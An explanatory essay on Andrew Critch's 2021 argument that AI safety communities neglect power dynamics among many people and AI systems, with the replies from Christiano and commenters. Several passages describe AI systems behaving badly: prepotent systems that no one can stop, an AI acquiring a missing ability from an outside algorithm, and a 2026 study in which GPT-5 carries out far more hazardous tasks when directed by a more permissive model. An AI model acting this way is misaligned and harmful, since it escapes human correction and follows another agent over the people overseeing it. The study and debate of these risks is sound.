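# Andrew Critch's argument that AI safety thinkers neglect power dynamics

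## Critch's earlier work and the question of many people with many AI systems

The mathematician and AI researcher Andrew Critch posted the essay *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot in our collective world-modeling* in 2021 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites that host much of the discussion about risks from advanced AI. Critch claims that the effective altruism and rationality communities have become systematically biased to ignore power dynamics, including how multiple people, institutions and AI systems bargain and compete. Power dynamics are how actors gain, use and lose the ability to make others act, and how this shapes outcomes. He traces the bias to the communities' history and habits, and he thinks they can correct it.

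LessWrong is a discussion site that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for people who want to reason better, and its regulars often call themselves rationalists. The Alignment Forum is its companion site for research on alignment, the problem of making advanced AI do what people intend. The alignment community consists of researchers and writers on that problem, many of whom post on these two sites. Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Under its earlier name, the Singularity Institute, it once accounted for a significant share of public discussion about the future of AI. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Many give high priority to lowering existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's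 future.

Critch belongs to the circles he writes about. His LessWrong profile lists a doctorate in mathematics from UC Berkeley, on applications of algebraic geometry to machine learning models. During the doctorate he co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. He has worked as an algorithmic stock trader at Jane Street Capital, a research fellow at MIRI, and a research scientist at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, his affiliation when the first of the works below came out.

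### Four ways of handing tasks to AI

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* is a long report by Critch and David Krueger (2020) on how ordinary AI research could affect the risk of human extinction. They go through 29 research directions and discuss how each might lower the risk and what harm it might do. Krueger was then a machine learning researcher at the Université de Montréal.

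"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" describes the relation between people and AI as delegation, in which people who want something done hand the task to one or more AI systems. The word avoids arguments that depend on an AI system having its own perspective. The paper then classifies situations by the number of human stakeholders and the number of AI systems, always in that order.

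- Single/single delegation: the company hands its scheduling to the one assistant.
- Single/multi delegation: the company runs several assistants, one for prices, one for routes and one for hiring, and each affects the others' work.
- Multi/single delegation: the company, two competitors and the port authority jointly instruct one assistant that allocates berths.
- Multi/multi delegation: the companies and the port authority each have assistants of their own, and these bargain with one another over berths and cargo.

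A company can count as a single stakeholder if its members agree enough and are organised well enough that the AI system could treat it as one person. Critch and Krueger do not specify when a real institution meets that condition.

On their account, successful delegation depends on three human abilities: comprehending how a system works and what it will do, instructing it, and regaining control when comprehension and instruction fail, for instance by switching it off. Much of this overlaps with single/single alignment, which means getting one AI system to do what its one user or owner wants. The freight company might be able to do all three with its own assistant and still not know what will happen when that assistant interacts with forty others at the port.

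Critch and Krueger worry most about AI systems they call prepotent. Deploying one would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and no group of people could then stop or reverse the change, even if all of them agreed to try. A prepotent system need not be smarter than humans in every field or have a single maker. In one of their scenarios, Group A deploys a powerful system that lacks some key ability, and Group B releases an open-source algorithm at about the same time. Group A's system finds the algorithm and uses it to acquire the missing ability. Neither group built a prepotent system on its own or had reason to check whether the combination was safe.

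### How one user and one system become many

Critch and Krueger think most technical research on catastrophic risk from AI had concentrated on the single/single case for two reasons. If AI caused human extinction, it would plainly have failed to do what humans wanted, and getting a system to do what even one person wants is still hard in many domains. They nevertheless call an exclusive focus on that case misleading, because social and economic forces can turn it into one with more people or more AI systems.

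The freight company's assistant could turn out to be far more powerful than anyone expected. Competitors, customers and governments might then press for ownership or a share of control. The people who built it might also discover that they disagree about how to use it. They may never have settled the question because they were unsure they would succeed, and the higher stakes could now divide them. Either development would leave several stakeholders instead of one, making the case multi/single.

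The number of assistants also grows. The first assistant's creators can make money by selling copies of it, and other research groups, having seen that such an assistant is possible, have commercial and intellectual reasons to build their own. These developments lead towards multi/multi delegation.

Critch and Krueger's "multiplicity thesis" holds that soon after someone finds methods for delegating effectively to one powerful AI system, there will likely be incentives for others to acquire a share of control, for institutions to replicate the system, or both. This modest claim about incentives leaves room for exceptions. A developer with a long lead could refuse to sell, guard its methods and hold outsiders off. The result would be a unipolar world, with a single dominant actor, rather than a multipolar world, with several powerful AI-enabled actors.

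The thesis also does not establish that a world of many stakeholders and many systems would be dangerous, and Critch and Krueger set out two opposed views. An optimist expects people to coordinate by ordinary means once they have good single/single tools. States agreed on the Montreal Protocol against ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage, and a community with no formal hierarchy wrote the internet's protocols. A pessimist points to the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which arose from competing firms' trading algorithms, and to the First World War, in which generals had not adapted to the machine gun. Critch and Krueger also imagine that, ten years from now, half of all people can suddenly think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might speed up, but so might pollution and attempts to seize power.

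The difference in speed between the historical cases somewhat favours the pessimist. Diplomats had years to respond to the ozone problem, while the flash crash was over in well under an hour. Critch and Krueger decline to predict which view will prove right. They make only the value judgement that it is wise to work out the technical problems of multi/multi delegation before society becomes unstable enough to need the answers.

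### The November 2020 ratings

Five months later, Critch (2020) took a sharper position in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, posted on 19 November. The post gives ten existing fields scores out of ten for helpfulness, educational value and neglect. Helpfulness is how much a field's likely products would lower existential risk, given that people with other aims will use them too. Educational value is how much a researcher worried about existential risk would learn from working in the field. Neglect compares the technical progress a field has made with the progress Critch thinks it needs. He called the scores entirely subjective and said he had deferred to essentially nobody in choosing them.

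| Research area | What it studies | Setting | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 (forecast for 2030) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Avoiding failures when conditions change after training | Zero/single | 1 | 4 | 3 (1) |
| Agent foundations | The theory of agents and their decisions | Zero/single | 3 | 8 | 8 (7) |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several systems that interact | Zero/multi | 2 | 6 | 4 (0) |
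| Preference learning | Learning what people want in a form AI can act on | Single/single | 1 | 4 | 1 (0) |
| Side-effect minimisation | Keeping a system from doing harm on the way to its goal | Single/single | 4 | 4 | 5 (4) |
| Human-robot interaction | How people and machines work together | Single/single | 6 | 7 | 4 (3) |
| Interpretability | Making a system's reasoning legible to people | Single/single | 8 | 6 | 6 (2) |
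| Fairness | Making automated decisions fair | Multi/single | 6 | 5 | 3 (2) |
| Computational social choice | Algorithms for group decisions | Multi/single | 7 | 7 | 5 (4) |
| Accountability | Holding people and institutions to account for AI's effects | Multi/multi | 8 | 3 | 7 (5) |

The three fields with several human stakeholders all score 6 or more for helpfulness. Interpretability, a single/single field, ties for the top score, partly because Critch expects institutions and nations to cooperate more easily when they can see into each other's systems. Multi-agent reinforcement learning gets only a 2, even though it involves many AI systems, because he expects companies to use it mainly for deploying fleets of fast-moving machines.

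Critch mostly values research for its usefulness to what he calls governance demands, meaning social and political pressure on AI developers to bring about or avoid some effect on society. A company can more easily dismiss a demand as impossible if the necessary technique is ten years of research away than if it is one year away. Computer scientists who start on the technique early therefore make the demand easier to impose. Daniel Filan, a commenter, objected that many such demands are unjust or useless, citing regulations that established firms shape to keep competitors out. Critch agreed that researchers should serve only legitimate demands.

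The low score for preference learning was the provocative one, because Critch applied the same judgment to alignment research in general. He said that roughly half of his motivation for writing was the worry that progress on single/single alignment is inadequate for preventing existential catastrophe. He thought such progress could even hurt, by speeding up the release of powerful systems and leaving less time for international treaties. Safety also becomes harder to ensure as the number of risky operations grows. If people and AI systems carry out a risky operation a million times, such as delegating a task, then being just 55% sure that every one is safe requires an average safety of about 99.99994% per operation, because 0.9999994 multiplied by itself a million times is about 0.55.

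Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose work on preference learning Critch had listed among the field's best, questioned whether the claim about speed held for robustness. If companies release a system as soon as its reliability reaches a fixed level, better research only brings the release date forward without making the released system more reliable. But if they release it when reliability and speed together reach some threshold, research on reliability makes the released system more reliable and somewhat slower. Critch replied that reliability dominates real decisions so strongly that he treats it as the only factor. Neither offered data on how companies decide, although much of Critch's case against alignment research depends on how they do.

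### Why companies would pursue single/single alignment anyway

Critch's low scores also reflect his belief that industry will do much of this work without encouragement. He argued that companies pay for robustness because they cannot sell products that break in new conditions, and that preference learning will be funded because advertisers have always needed to know what people want. He also expected interpretability to attract investment, since developers who cannot understand their own systems will struggle to improve them.

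The same incentives weaken once several parties are involved. If the freight company's assistant sends cargo to the wrong city, the company loses customers and fixes the assistant. If forty companies' assistants together congest the port, the harm falls mostly on other people, and no single company is at fault. Critch observed that most legal systems find it easier to define and punish harms that have one responsible party. He therefore expected developers to meet the legal standard for selling a product while harms from interaction continued. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, interviewed him about ARCHES in September 2020. According to its summary, he considered the most likely source of existential risk to be such harms to third parties, arising from competition among many AI systems and stakeholders.

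He also expected companies to sell aligned AI widely once they had it, because sales would bring in money and information, hoarding would look anti-social, and politicians would prefer the technology to be shared. Society would then become too complicated and fast for people to monitor, so algorithms would have to help hold other algorithms to account. He thought existing law could not stably manage such an economy. He granted that he might be wrong about wide distribution, and welcomed research on the case where a few developers keep the technology to themselves.

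Some readers doubted the first step. A commenter called Nisan wrote that Critch's view would hold if any product that passed internal review and avoided immediate lawsuits were aligned well enough not to end the world, but Nisan did not believe this. Under the *Power dynamics* post, another commenter recalled the argument that companies will solve single/single alignment "by default" but remained pessimistic, expecting the goals of advanced systems to be opaque, unstable and distorted compared with what their makers intended. These doubts are serious because, although commercial pressure does produce systems that customers will pay for, a system could satisfy its customers for years and still fail in a rare situation with enormous stakes. If the doubters are right, single/single alignment deserves more outside effort than Critch's scores imply. The multiplicity thesis doesn't depend on whether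 they are right, since it concerns what happens after somebody solves single/single alignment.

Christiano also objected that firms and governments could use single/single techniques as they stand, and that AI systems representing individual people could take part in markets and democracies. He agreed that institutions need improving but doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it. He asked which remaining risks technical research could address. Critch's post had described the danger only in general terms. Christiano's position is close to the optimistic view in ARCHES.

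### From the ratings to the charge of neglect

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, also asked for more detail. Kosoy distinguished "atomic" alignment, of one system with one user, from "social" alignment, of all AI systems with society. Kosoy argued that which should come first depends on how hard each is, how fast each would advance unaided and whether progress on one requires progress on the other, and that Critch had not shown that the answers favoured social alignment. Critch replied by pointing to a new post he had written to illustrate the kind of failure that made up most of his estimated probability of human extinction from AI.

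That post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, appeared on 31 March 2021 and contains stories in which humanity dies out without any single person or machine causing it. *Power dynamics as a blind spot* came next and was online by 5 June 2021, when a comment elsewhere on LessWrong linked to it.

By then Critch had been making the case for about a year. He reported that he had found it much harder to interest LessWrong's readers in multi/multi questions than to interest morally conscious AI researchers with no close ties to effective altruism or the rationality community. More than one LessWrong reader had told him privately that the topic probably didn't matter, because communities that reason so carefully would have noticed it if it did, and that the outside researchers who cared about it had picked up a bias from their institutions. Critch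 believed that these readers spoke in good faith, but he wrote the new post to argue that the bias was in their own communities.

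## Why Critch thinks the neglect arose

The readers who told Critch that multi/multi questions probably didn't matter were treating their community's lack of interest as evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the community was to ignore the topic even if it mattered. Suppose a reader starts at even odds that multi/multi questions are important, and believes that careful thinkers ignore nine in ten unimportant topics but only one in ten important ones. The community's lack of interest then moves the odds to nine to one against importance. If some feature of the community would make it ignore eight in ten important topics of this kind, the odds move only to nine to eight against.

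*Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot*, which Critch posted on 1 June 2021, proposes five such features. He labels each with an "epistemic status", a LessWrong custom in which writers state how sure they are and on what basis. Four of the five labels include the words "personal experience" or "speculation".

### Silence to avoid a race

Critch says that influential rationalists for a time deliberately avoided discussing competition over AI, and that he sometimes did so himself. They feared that talk about whose values powerful AI would carry might alarm companies and states, and even lead them to war. He thinks this caution made sense given the Singularity Institute's influence at the time. He says this history rests on "somewhat-publicly verifiable" facts and trends.

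Critch's main evidence is a remark that Yudkowsky made in a semi-private group and allowed him to share. Yudkowsky recalled a vague sense of common purpose among people working on alignment, "a fragile equilibrium" that he had to defend "every time some wise fool sniffed and said 'Friendly to who?'" ("Friendly AI" was his early term for AI that is good for humanity.) He held Elon Musk, who co-founded the AI company OpenAI in 2015, "a little responsible" for destroying it, though he allowed that somebody much weaker might have done the same. One commenter pointed to Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), in which he proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. One of his aims was to give people no motive to fight over the AI's initial design.

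So the worry was real, and Yudkowsky had it early, but he was plainly thinking about conflict between people and looking for a way around it. Someone who deliberately avoids mentioning a topic knows what he is leaving out, so his silence isn't yet a bias. It becomes one if newcomers learn the subject from what the leaders wrote and conclude that there was nothing more to say. Critch does not describe this step, though his warning about a "filter-bubble" with a lot of inertia seems to depend on it.

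Critch argues that by 2021 the reason for silence no longer applied. OpenAI and DeepMind were separate companies, the American and Chinese governments had declared AI important, and staying quiet on LessWrong would change neither fact. He leaves open whether the old worry had been sound or whether competition was coming anyway and the community had overrated its own influence. One commenter thought this was much too lenient, writing that it was "blindingly obvious in 1995" that competition would probably decide the outcome, so trying to ignore it was never an innocent mistake. The commenter offered no evidence about what people knew in 1995. Even if the commenter is right, that only makes the early leaders more blameworthy. It doesn't refute Critch's causal claim, since both think the silence happened.

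### Resistance to "whose values?"

As a graduate student, around 2010 to 2013, Critch often told people that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Some responded by asking who would decide how safe it should be, or whose values it would serve once it was safe. In his experience, these questions nearly always led the conversation away from extinction, and hardly ever towards how several parties might prevent it together. He grew resistant to anyone who raised them. By 2015 he thought that relations among many stakeholders would affect existential risk, even at a technical level. When he said so to other people worried about extinction, he often met the resistance he used to feel. He compares this resistance to an immune response and guesses that many readers have had the same experience.

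Joe Carlsmith independently describes this reaction in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). He says that when somebody asks "aligned with whom?", people who share Yudkowsky's outlook are frustrated that the questioner has turned to "monkey politics" when they think everyone is about to die. Carlsmith grants that the question can divide people and spur a race, and that the answer won't matter if everybody dies, but he still thinks it is important to ask.

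That corroborates Critch's anecdote and shows why the resistance is partly reasonable. People who expect extinction unless somebody solves alignment have good cause to object when others change the subject. But it is a mistake to object to Critch on those grounds, because he raises power dynamics in order to talk about extinction.

### Aversion to politics

Critch also suspects a general aversion to politics, a claim he labels "observation + speculation". He connects this aversion with Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, which argues that humans evolved in conditions where taking the wrong side in a political argument could get a person killed. Yudkowsky says people therefore treat arguments as soldiers, and once they know their side, they support every argument for it and attack every argument against it. Yudkowsky's narrow advice is that a writer making a point about science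 or reasoning should avoid examples from current politics, and should use something like Louis XVI and the French Revolution if the point is itself political. He complains about a standard AI problem about whether Nixon, a Quaker and a Republican, was a pacifist, because it distracts readers and may make Republicans feel unwelcome. He says outright that he isn't asking people to be apolitical.

Critch quotes that disclaimer, but he is concerned with the essay's effects. The essay opens with the claim that people "go funny in the head" when they talk about politics. Readers who doubt they can resist this may stop thinking about politics, lose practice at it, and help create a culture that selects for people who dislike the subject. Others had noticed similar effects. *"Politics is the mind-killer" is the mind-killer* (2012) proposed relaxing LessWrong's "no-politics" norm, on the grounds that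 it had expanded beyond what Yudkowsky intended. In 2019, another LessWrong writer complained that a careless reading of his essay had put them off politics for years.

To show how prominent *Politics is the Mind-Killer* is, Critch counted 32 posts that cite it and have at least 32 points from readers' votes. The essay's citation list supports his count, since it now shows well over 30 LessWrong posts from before June 2021 with that many points. But people cite an essay for many reasons. The list includes the 2012 complaint and Critch's own post, whose 189 points put it among the ten highest-scoring entries. A community with a strong aversion to the subject might have scored it lower. The count measures how well known the essay is, but a count of posts on politics or on competing AI systems would have been a better test of avoidance.

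Critch's other evidence is that at least five people in the community, all of whom he respects as intellectuals, told him they find it hard to think about topics on which they disagree with friends or co-workers. He doesn't report how many people he talked to, and plenty of people outside the community might say the same. One commenter, who broadly shared his impression of an anti-politics bias, noted that LessWrong readers still like posts on voting theory, which are openly political.

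Another commenter suggested a deeper cause, which is that rationalists and effective altruists tend to favour "mistake theory" over "conflict theory". Mistake theory treats political disputes as errors that people can resolve by reasoning together, while conflict theory treats them as fights between opposed interests. People who trust discussion have an emotional reason to doubt that power matters much, because discussion may not settle a struggle for power. Someone replied that this was surprising, since one of the community's favourite thought experiments, an AI that turns everything into paperclips, is about a huge imbalance of power. But that thought experiment usually has one dominant AI, so a person could think about it for years without considering how several powerful actors might bargain.

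### MIRI's choice of the simplest case

After changing its name, MIRI wanted to establish itself as a research institution and needed precise objectives. Its 2015 research agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, concerned one AI agent and one principal, the person or group the agent acts for. Critch approves of that as a starting point, because mathematicians learn to approach a confusing subject through its simplest non-trivial example.

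Critch says that the account up to this point is publicly verifiable and that the rest is speculation. He suggests that MIRI's friends over-defended the framing because they were really defending MIRI. In 2015 the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng was publicly comparing worries about advanced AI to worries about overpopulation on Mars. MIRI's defenders often had to insist that a powerful AI system could be misaligned at all, and had less occasion to add that people would also disagree about how to use powerful systems and that society would need ways to handle those disagreements.

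One commenter doubted that explaining the neglect required this history. The commenter argued that fewer people work on multi/multi problems because they are harder, as in nearly all research. As an example from game theory, the commenter said that the Stag Hunt has attracted fewer results than the Prisoner's Dilemma because it involves several agents reasoning about several others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In the Stag Hunt, hunters who work together catch a stag, a hunter who tries it alone gets nothing, and anyone can settle for a hare. The comparison is weak, since theorists study both games with two players and with many, and the commenter gave no counts of results. The commenter nevertheless gave MIRI's framing more weight than Critch did, and thought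 that a mild over-commitment to simple cases could explain the community's distaste for the topic.

### Problems without a solution in sight

Finally, Critch attributes the neglect to a habit he has seen in many people, who ignore a problem until a solution looks plausible and come to believe that the problem doesn't exist. MIRI suffered from this for years, as people asked what a solution to alignment would look like, got no answer, and decided that alignment was not a real problem. From personal experience and reflection, Critch thinks that the problem of developing AI for cooperation was in a similar state in 2021. He saw *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) as a good start towards well-defined problems.

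Allan Dafoe worked at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, and most of his co-authors worked at DeepMind. They ask how AI research could help people and machines find outcomes that leave them all better off. This requires understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments they will believe, and building institutions. For example, a self-driving car may need to cross several lanes of busy traffic. A car in one of those lanes might make room, but only if the first car can commit to moving on and not staying in that lane.

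Dafoe and colleagues call alignment a "vertical" problem, because it has a clear principal, and cooperation a "horizontal" one, because several principals' preferences count. They observe that work on alignment and on human-machine interaction gives relatively low priority to bargaining, credible communication, trust and commitment. This supports Critch's claim from outside LessWrong, but the support isn't fully independent of him, since they thank him and cite ARCHES.

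Dafoe and colleagues also found an imbalance in AI research more generally. In papers on machine learning and reinforcement learning, around 10–15% of citations to multi-agent research were to research on pure conflict, such as chess. The figure was 2% for economics papers and 4% for other multi-agent papers. These numbers are rough because Dafoe and colleagues sorted the papers by keywords.

Part of the explanation, they suggest, is that two-player games of pure conflict are unusually easy to solve. Let the matrix A list the first player's winnings, which are the second player's losses, and let x and y be the probabilities with which the two players choose their moves. Then

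max over x of min over y of xᵀAy = min over y of max over x of xᵀAy.

When two players' interests are directly opposed, the most the first player can guarantee itself is the least the second player can hold it to. A computer can find that solution efficiently, and each player can carry out its part without negotiating. When the players' interests partly overlap, there may be several stable outcomes that favour different players, and the players have to settle on one.

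That is much better evidence for the difficulty explanation than the Stag Hunt, and it concerns researchers whom LessWrong's history can hardly have shaped. It also fits Critch's observation that more solvable problems get more attention. Difficulty can justify working on something else, but it can't justify deciding that the problem is unimportant, as Critch had heard people do in conversation.

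Critch names influences that worked against the neglect. Yudkowsky wrote *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) to help the community think about situations with many agents. Work from 2015 on reflective oracles, a mathematical device for agents that reason about one another, also dealt with several agents, but Critch thinks it was too technical to have much effect. One commenter hadn't seen that work mentioned in years. Since *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* came out, he wrote, the blind spot "might be starting to clear up".

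Five years later, safety research has only partly caught up. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes trustworthy interaction among AI agents, but notes that developers have yet to apply the relevant techniques to the most advanced systems. According to *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), safety research has "overwhelmingly developed within a single-agent threat model". In its experiments, GPT-5 fully carried out 22.5% of hazardous tasks when working alone, and 61.2% of the same tasks when working as the subordinate of a more permissive model. These experiments tested several models in one chain of command, which is still far from the case of rival groups whose AI systems bargain with one another.

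### From a plausible origin to an actual bias

Even if all five causes operated, the community could still have judged multi/multi questions fairly. Critch partly accepts this. In the comments, he wrote that he was more confident that the community was weak at thinking about power than in any particular explanation for this weakness. He added another possible cause: people who fear manipulation may come to see any deliberate attempt to shift power as manipulative, and then avoid thinking about power at all.

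The main evidence in *Power dynamics* for the weakness itself is Critch's report that outside AI researchers were easier to interest than LessWrong's readers. The dispute over causes depends on this comparison. Difficulty should put off both groups, so a real difference between them would point to something particular to LessWrong. But Critch gives no figures, and the outside researchers may have been more willing to agree because they had no rival priority to defend.

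Some commenters gave ordinary reasons for dividing up the work. One knew that power dynamics were important but had chosen to specialise in aligning AI with a single entity and leave the rest to governance researchers. Another was keen on technical work to improve cooperation, but didn't think it obviously more useful than alignment research, and denied that an aversion to politics easily explained the disagreement. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) likewise calls the risks "systematically underappreciated and understudied" without alleging bias. It gives two reasons: advanced multi-agent systems were still rare, and researchers had not yet solved the simpler problem of making one system safe.

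Such explanations help Critch's immediate case. If people avoided the problem because it was hard, or because few such systems existed, their silence is little evidence of whether it matters. But these explanations also weaken his charge of systematic bias, since people can neglect an important problem for sensible reasons.

One reader found the whole case abstract and asked what the community had lost by trusting *Politics is the Mind-Killer* too much, and what a persuaded reader should do differently. The post has no concrete answer, and in the comments Critch adds little more than a request that the community make room for thinking and writing about power among many stakeholders. Another commenter came closer to identifying a loss. This person searched LessWrong for "confidence building measures", the steps rival states take to reassure each other and lower the risk of war, and found five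 mentions, of which two were the commenter's own, two were incidental, and one was a substantial discussion. A search for a single phrase will miss discussions that use other words, but this one points to knowledge the community could have been using. That knowledge is about keeping the peace, whereas Christiano replied to Critch that most of the five causes explain a reluctance to fight over who holds power.

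## What exactly is neglected: studying conflict or shifting power

In the comments on *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot*, Christiano said he thought Critch had combined two activities that LessWrong's readers treat very differently. Studying conflict, which he called X, means thinking about how conflict works and how it affects people's ability to get the things they all want, and acting accordingly. Shifting power, which he called Y, means thinking about how actions change the balance of power and how one should try to change it, and acting accordingly. Both involve thought and action, but the aim of studying conflict is to make conflicts less harmful for everybody, while the aim of shifting power is to change who wins them.

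Christiano said that the alignment community traditionally avoids shifting power but studies conflict a lot. He roughly estimated that less than 2% of NeurIPS 2020, a large machine learning conference, concerned situations with several AI systems, compared with 10–20% of the work of the rationality and effective altruism communities. He counted work on game theory among AI systems, alignment schemes with several principals, protocols for cooperation, and designs that let one organisation reassure another about its AI. He added that the communities did this work even though many of their technical beliefs pointed to a unipolar future.

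Christiano's figures are one person's impressions, and the two percentages are shares of different totals. NeurIPS accepted about 1,900 papers that year, so 2% would be 38 papers, which could equal the output of a much smaller community. A share is still a better measure of bias than a count, because it shows what people choose to work on. But it can't show whether they neglect a topic unless we know what share the topic deserves. Critch attributes most of the risk of extinction from AI to failures among many actors, so he could accept Christiano's figures and still find 15% far too low.

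More broadly, Christiano argued that Critch's reasons mostly explain why people avoid shifting power. He read Yudkowsky's complaint about Musk as an objection to his trying to change which group would hold power, not to the analysis of such fights. He said that LessWrong's members often bring up *Politics is the Mind-Killer* when somebody starts doing politics on the site. People who struggle to think about topics on which their friends disagree will find it harder to discuss who deserves power than a technical question about bargaining. Alignment researchers often raise the study of conflict, both as a topic and as a reason for their own work. In Christiano's experience, attempts to discuss shifting power derail conversations about alignment perhaps ten times as often as attempts to discuss the study of conflict.

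He granted that people who dislike doing politics may come to dislike talking about it, but he thought Critch had not shown this link. He cared about the distinction because he saw strong social pressure outside the community to turn any discussion of alignment into one about who should have power. He was sympathetic to both activities but thought additional study of conflict would do more good. He had chosen to look for outcomes in which everyone gains, a preference he called somewhat unpopular among morally conscious AI researchers.

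That last remark suggests another reason why Critch found such researchers easier to interest than LessWrong's readers. If they already cared about who holds power, they may have been responding to that part of his case. His experience would then be evidence that LessWrong's readers are less interested in politics, but not evidence of how well they study conflict.

### A researcher and two AI companies

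Suppose a researcher has found a cheaper way to train AI systems and is deciding whether to take it to Alder, a company that trails its rival Birch. Studying conflict means asking whether a closer race would make both companies cut their safety tests, and whether they could agree not to. Thinking about shifting power means asking whether the world would be better off with Alder ahead.

Some invented numbers show how the questions interact. The researcher values a future led by Alder at 100, one led by Birch at 80, and a catastrophe at 0. Alder has a 40% chance of finishing first, and the risk of catastrophe is 5%. The expected value of staying out is then

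0.95 × (0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 80) = 83.6.

Helping Alder raises its chance of finishing first to 60%, which raises the average value of a safe outcome from 88 to 92. But it also makes the race closer, and so changes the risk of catastrophe to some new value r. Helping is worthwhile only if

(1 − r) × 92 > 83.6,

which means that r must be below about 9%.

A supporter of Birch would swap the 100 and the 80 but could still agree with the researcher about r. That supports Christiano's view that studying conflict resembles other technical work, whereas shifting power is something people quarrel over. But the researcher needs both kinds of thinking to decide. Somebody who compares only 92 with 88 will help Alder even if the closer race is likely to kill everyone.

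### Critch's reply

Critch agreed that the two activities differ but said his thesis didn't depend on the difference, because he saw a weakness in both. He preferred to divide the subject into thinking about how power dynamics play out, working out which actions are best given that, and taking those actions. The researcher would predict how Alder and Birch will respond, decide whether helping Alder is best, and then help or stay out.

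With this division, Critch can offer fear of manipulation as the link that Christiano found missing, because people who avoid acting on a theory of power may also avoid thinking about it. Christiano found this fear very plausible as a reason people avoid trying to shift power, but "kind of a stretch" as a reason they don't study conflict. His doubt seems reasonable. If fear of manipulation had kept people from studying conflict, LessWrong should have had little discussion of game theory among AI systems, and Critch did not dispute that it had a fair amount.

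Critch also sketched a causal model with five factors:

- A: anxiety, fear, disgust or anger about being manipulated
- B: a filter bubble around early effective altruist accounts of AI, which centred on one stakeholder and one system
- C: commitment to rationality
- S: skill at thinking about power dynamics
- D: disdain for people who have that skill

In this model A raises C, presumably because people who hate being manipulated learn to reason carefully, and C raises S. Critch thinks this is probably why the community thinks about power better than mainstream AI researchers do. But A also lowers S in people who respond to their anxiety by avoiding the topic. Together these effects make it easy for people to form a filter bubble in which they ignore power dynamics around AI and count on single/single alignment to save the world. Critch proposes leaving C alone and making people's fear of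 manipulation better calibrated.

The model is hard to test because A raises S through C but lowers it through avoidance. The total effect can be positive or negative, depending on which effect is larger, so a community that is good at thinking about power would fit the model as well as one that is bad at it. Testing the model would require measuring fear, avoidance and skill in the same people. None of the effects Critch lists involves D, although he says elsewhere in the comment that the community mostly disdains people who are skilled at shifting power.

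Critch was worried about the average LessWrong reader and the average AI researcher interested in alignment. He made clear that he wasn't criticizing Christiano, who he knew was thinking about bargaining, and he encouraged readers to work for Christiano.

### A change of comparison

Critch's reply also changed his comparison group. His post had compared the community with AI researchers outside it. In the comments, he agreed that the community was "clearly over-performing" the average AI researcher in thinking about the future, but said he was concerned that it fell short of "the most skilled people who are going around shifting the balance of power".

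Both comparisons could be right, since people can think about a topic more than others do and still be hard to persuade of its importance, or think about it badly. But the two comparisons need different evidence. To compare how open people are to the topic, somebody could show an argument for multi/multi research to AI researchers and to LessWrong readers with similar experience, and count how many in each group take an interest. Half of each group would read a version about bargaining failures, and the other half a version about who will control AI. If the groups differed only on the version about control, that would support Christiano.

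Comparing AI safety thinkers with skilled political operators would require a test of skill, such as asking LessWrong readers, political staff and executives to predict the results of boardroom disputes and treaty talks. Even if the LessWrong readers did much worse, that wouldn't establish the bias Critch describes, because nearly any group of researchers would be worse at politics than the best politicians. A fairer comparison would be with specialists in nuclear arms control, who also have to understand power but don't have much themselves.

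Critch offered neither kind of evidence and didn't name any of the skilled people he had in mind. Christiano took the new comparison as a further sign that Critch was talking about shifting power, and Critch's wording strongly supports that reading.

### "Power" or "bargaining"

One commenter thought Critch's argument was decent but expected the phrase "power dynamics" to make some readers dismiss it, and thought those readers would be right to. In the commenter's view, "power" as political scientists use it is a kind of statistical summary that may help predict who gets their way but doesn't explain how. The commenter proposed "bargaining dynamics" instead because it points to the parts of the subject that people can model in detail.

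Another commenter replied that such models often miss how power works, because power is partly recursive. A general has power because officers obey, and the officers obey partly because the general has power. Everyone watches everyone else and adjusts, so a belief can have effects of its own, as when a rumour starts a stampede. This commenter thought game theory was still far from describing most important cases. The reply was that game theory comes much closer beyond the basics, especially in the work of Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied threats and coordination.

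Suppose each of ten officers will obey the general only if at least five of the other nine do. All ten obeying is a stable outcome, and so is all ten staying at home. Even a false rumour that six have deserted can move them from obedience to desertion. Game theory can therefore model the recursion, but an analyst can't work out from the equations alone which of the two outcomes to expect. Schelling argued that people often settle on whichever outcome stands out to all of them, perhaps because of precedent. To know what stands out, the analyst has to know something about the officers and their history.

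"Bargaining" may also be too narrow. In *Three Notions of "Power"*, John Wentworth distinguishes dominance, such as a Chinese emperor's authority over his subjects, from bargaining power, such as the money an Instagram founder received when Facebook bought the 13-person company for $1 billion. The third notion is the ability to get what one wants, as when the farmer Benjamin Jesty protected his family from smallpox in 1774 by infecting them with cowpox, the same year the disease killed the king of France.

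Wentworth doubts that highly capable AI systems will rely much on dominance. One commenter disagreed, arguing that dominance underlies defence, law and taxes. If so, "bargaining dynamics" would leave out part of what Critch wanted people to think about. Adopting the new phrase wouldn't settle Critch's dispute with Christiano either, because people can study bargaining to prevent failures or to get a larger share for their own side.

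### Mistake theory and specialisation

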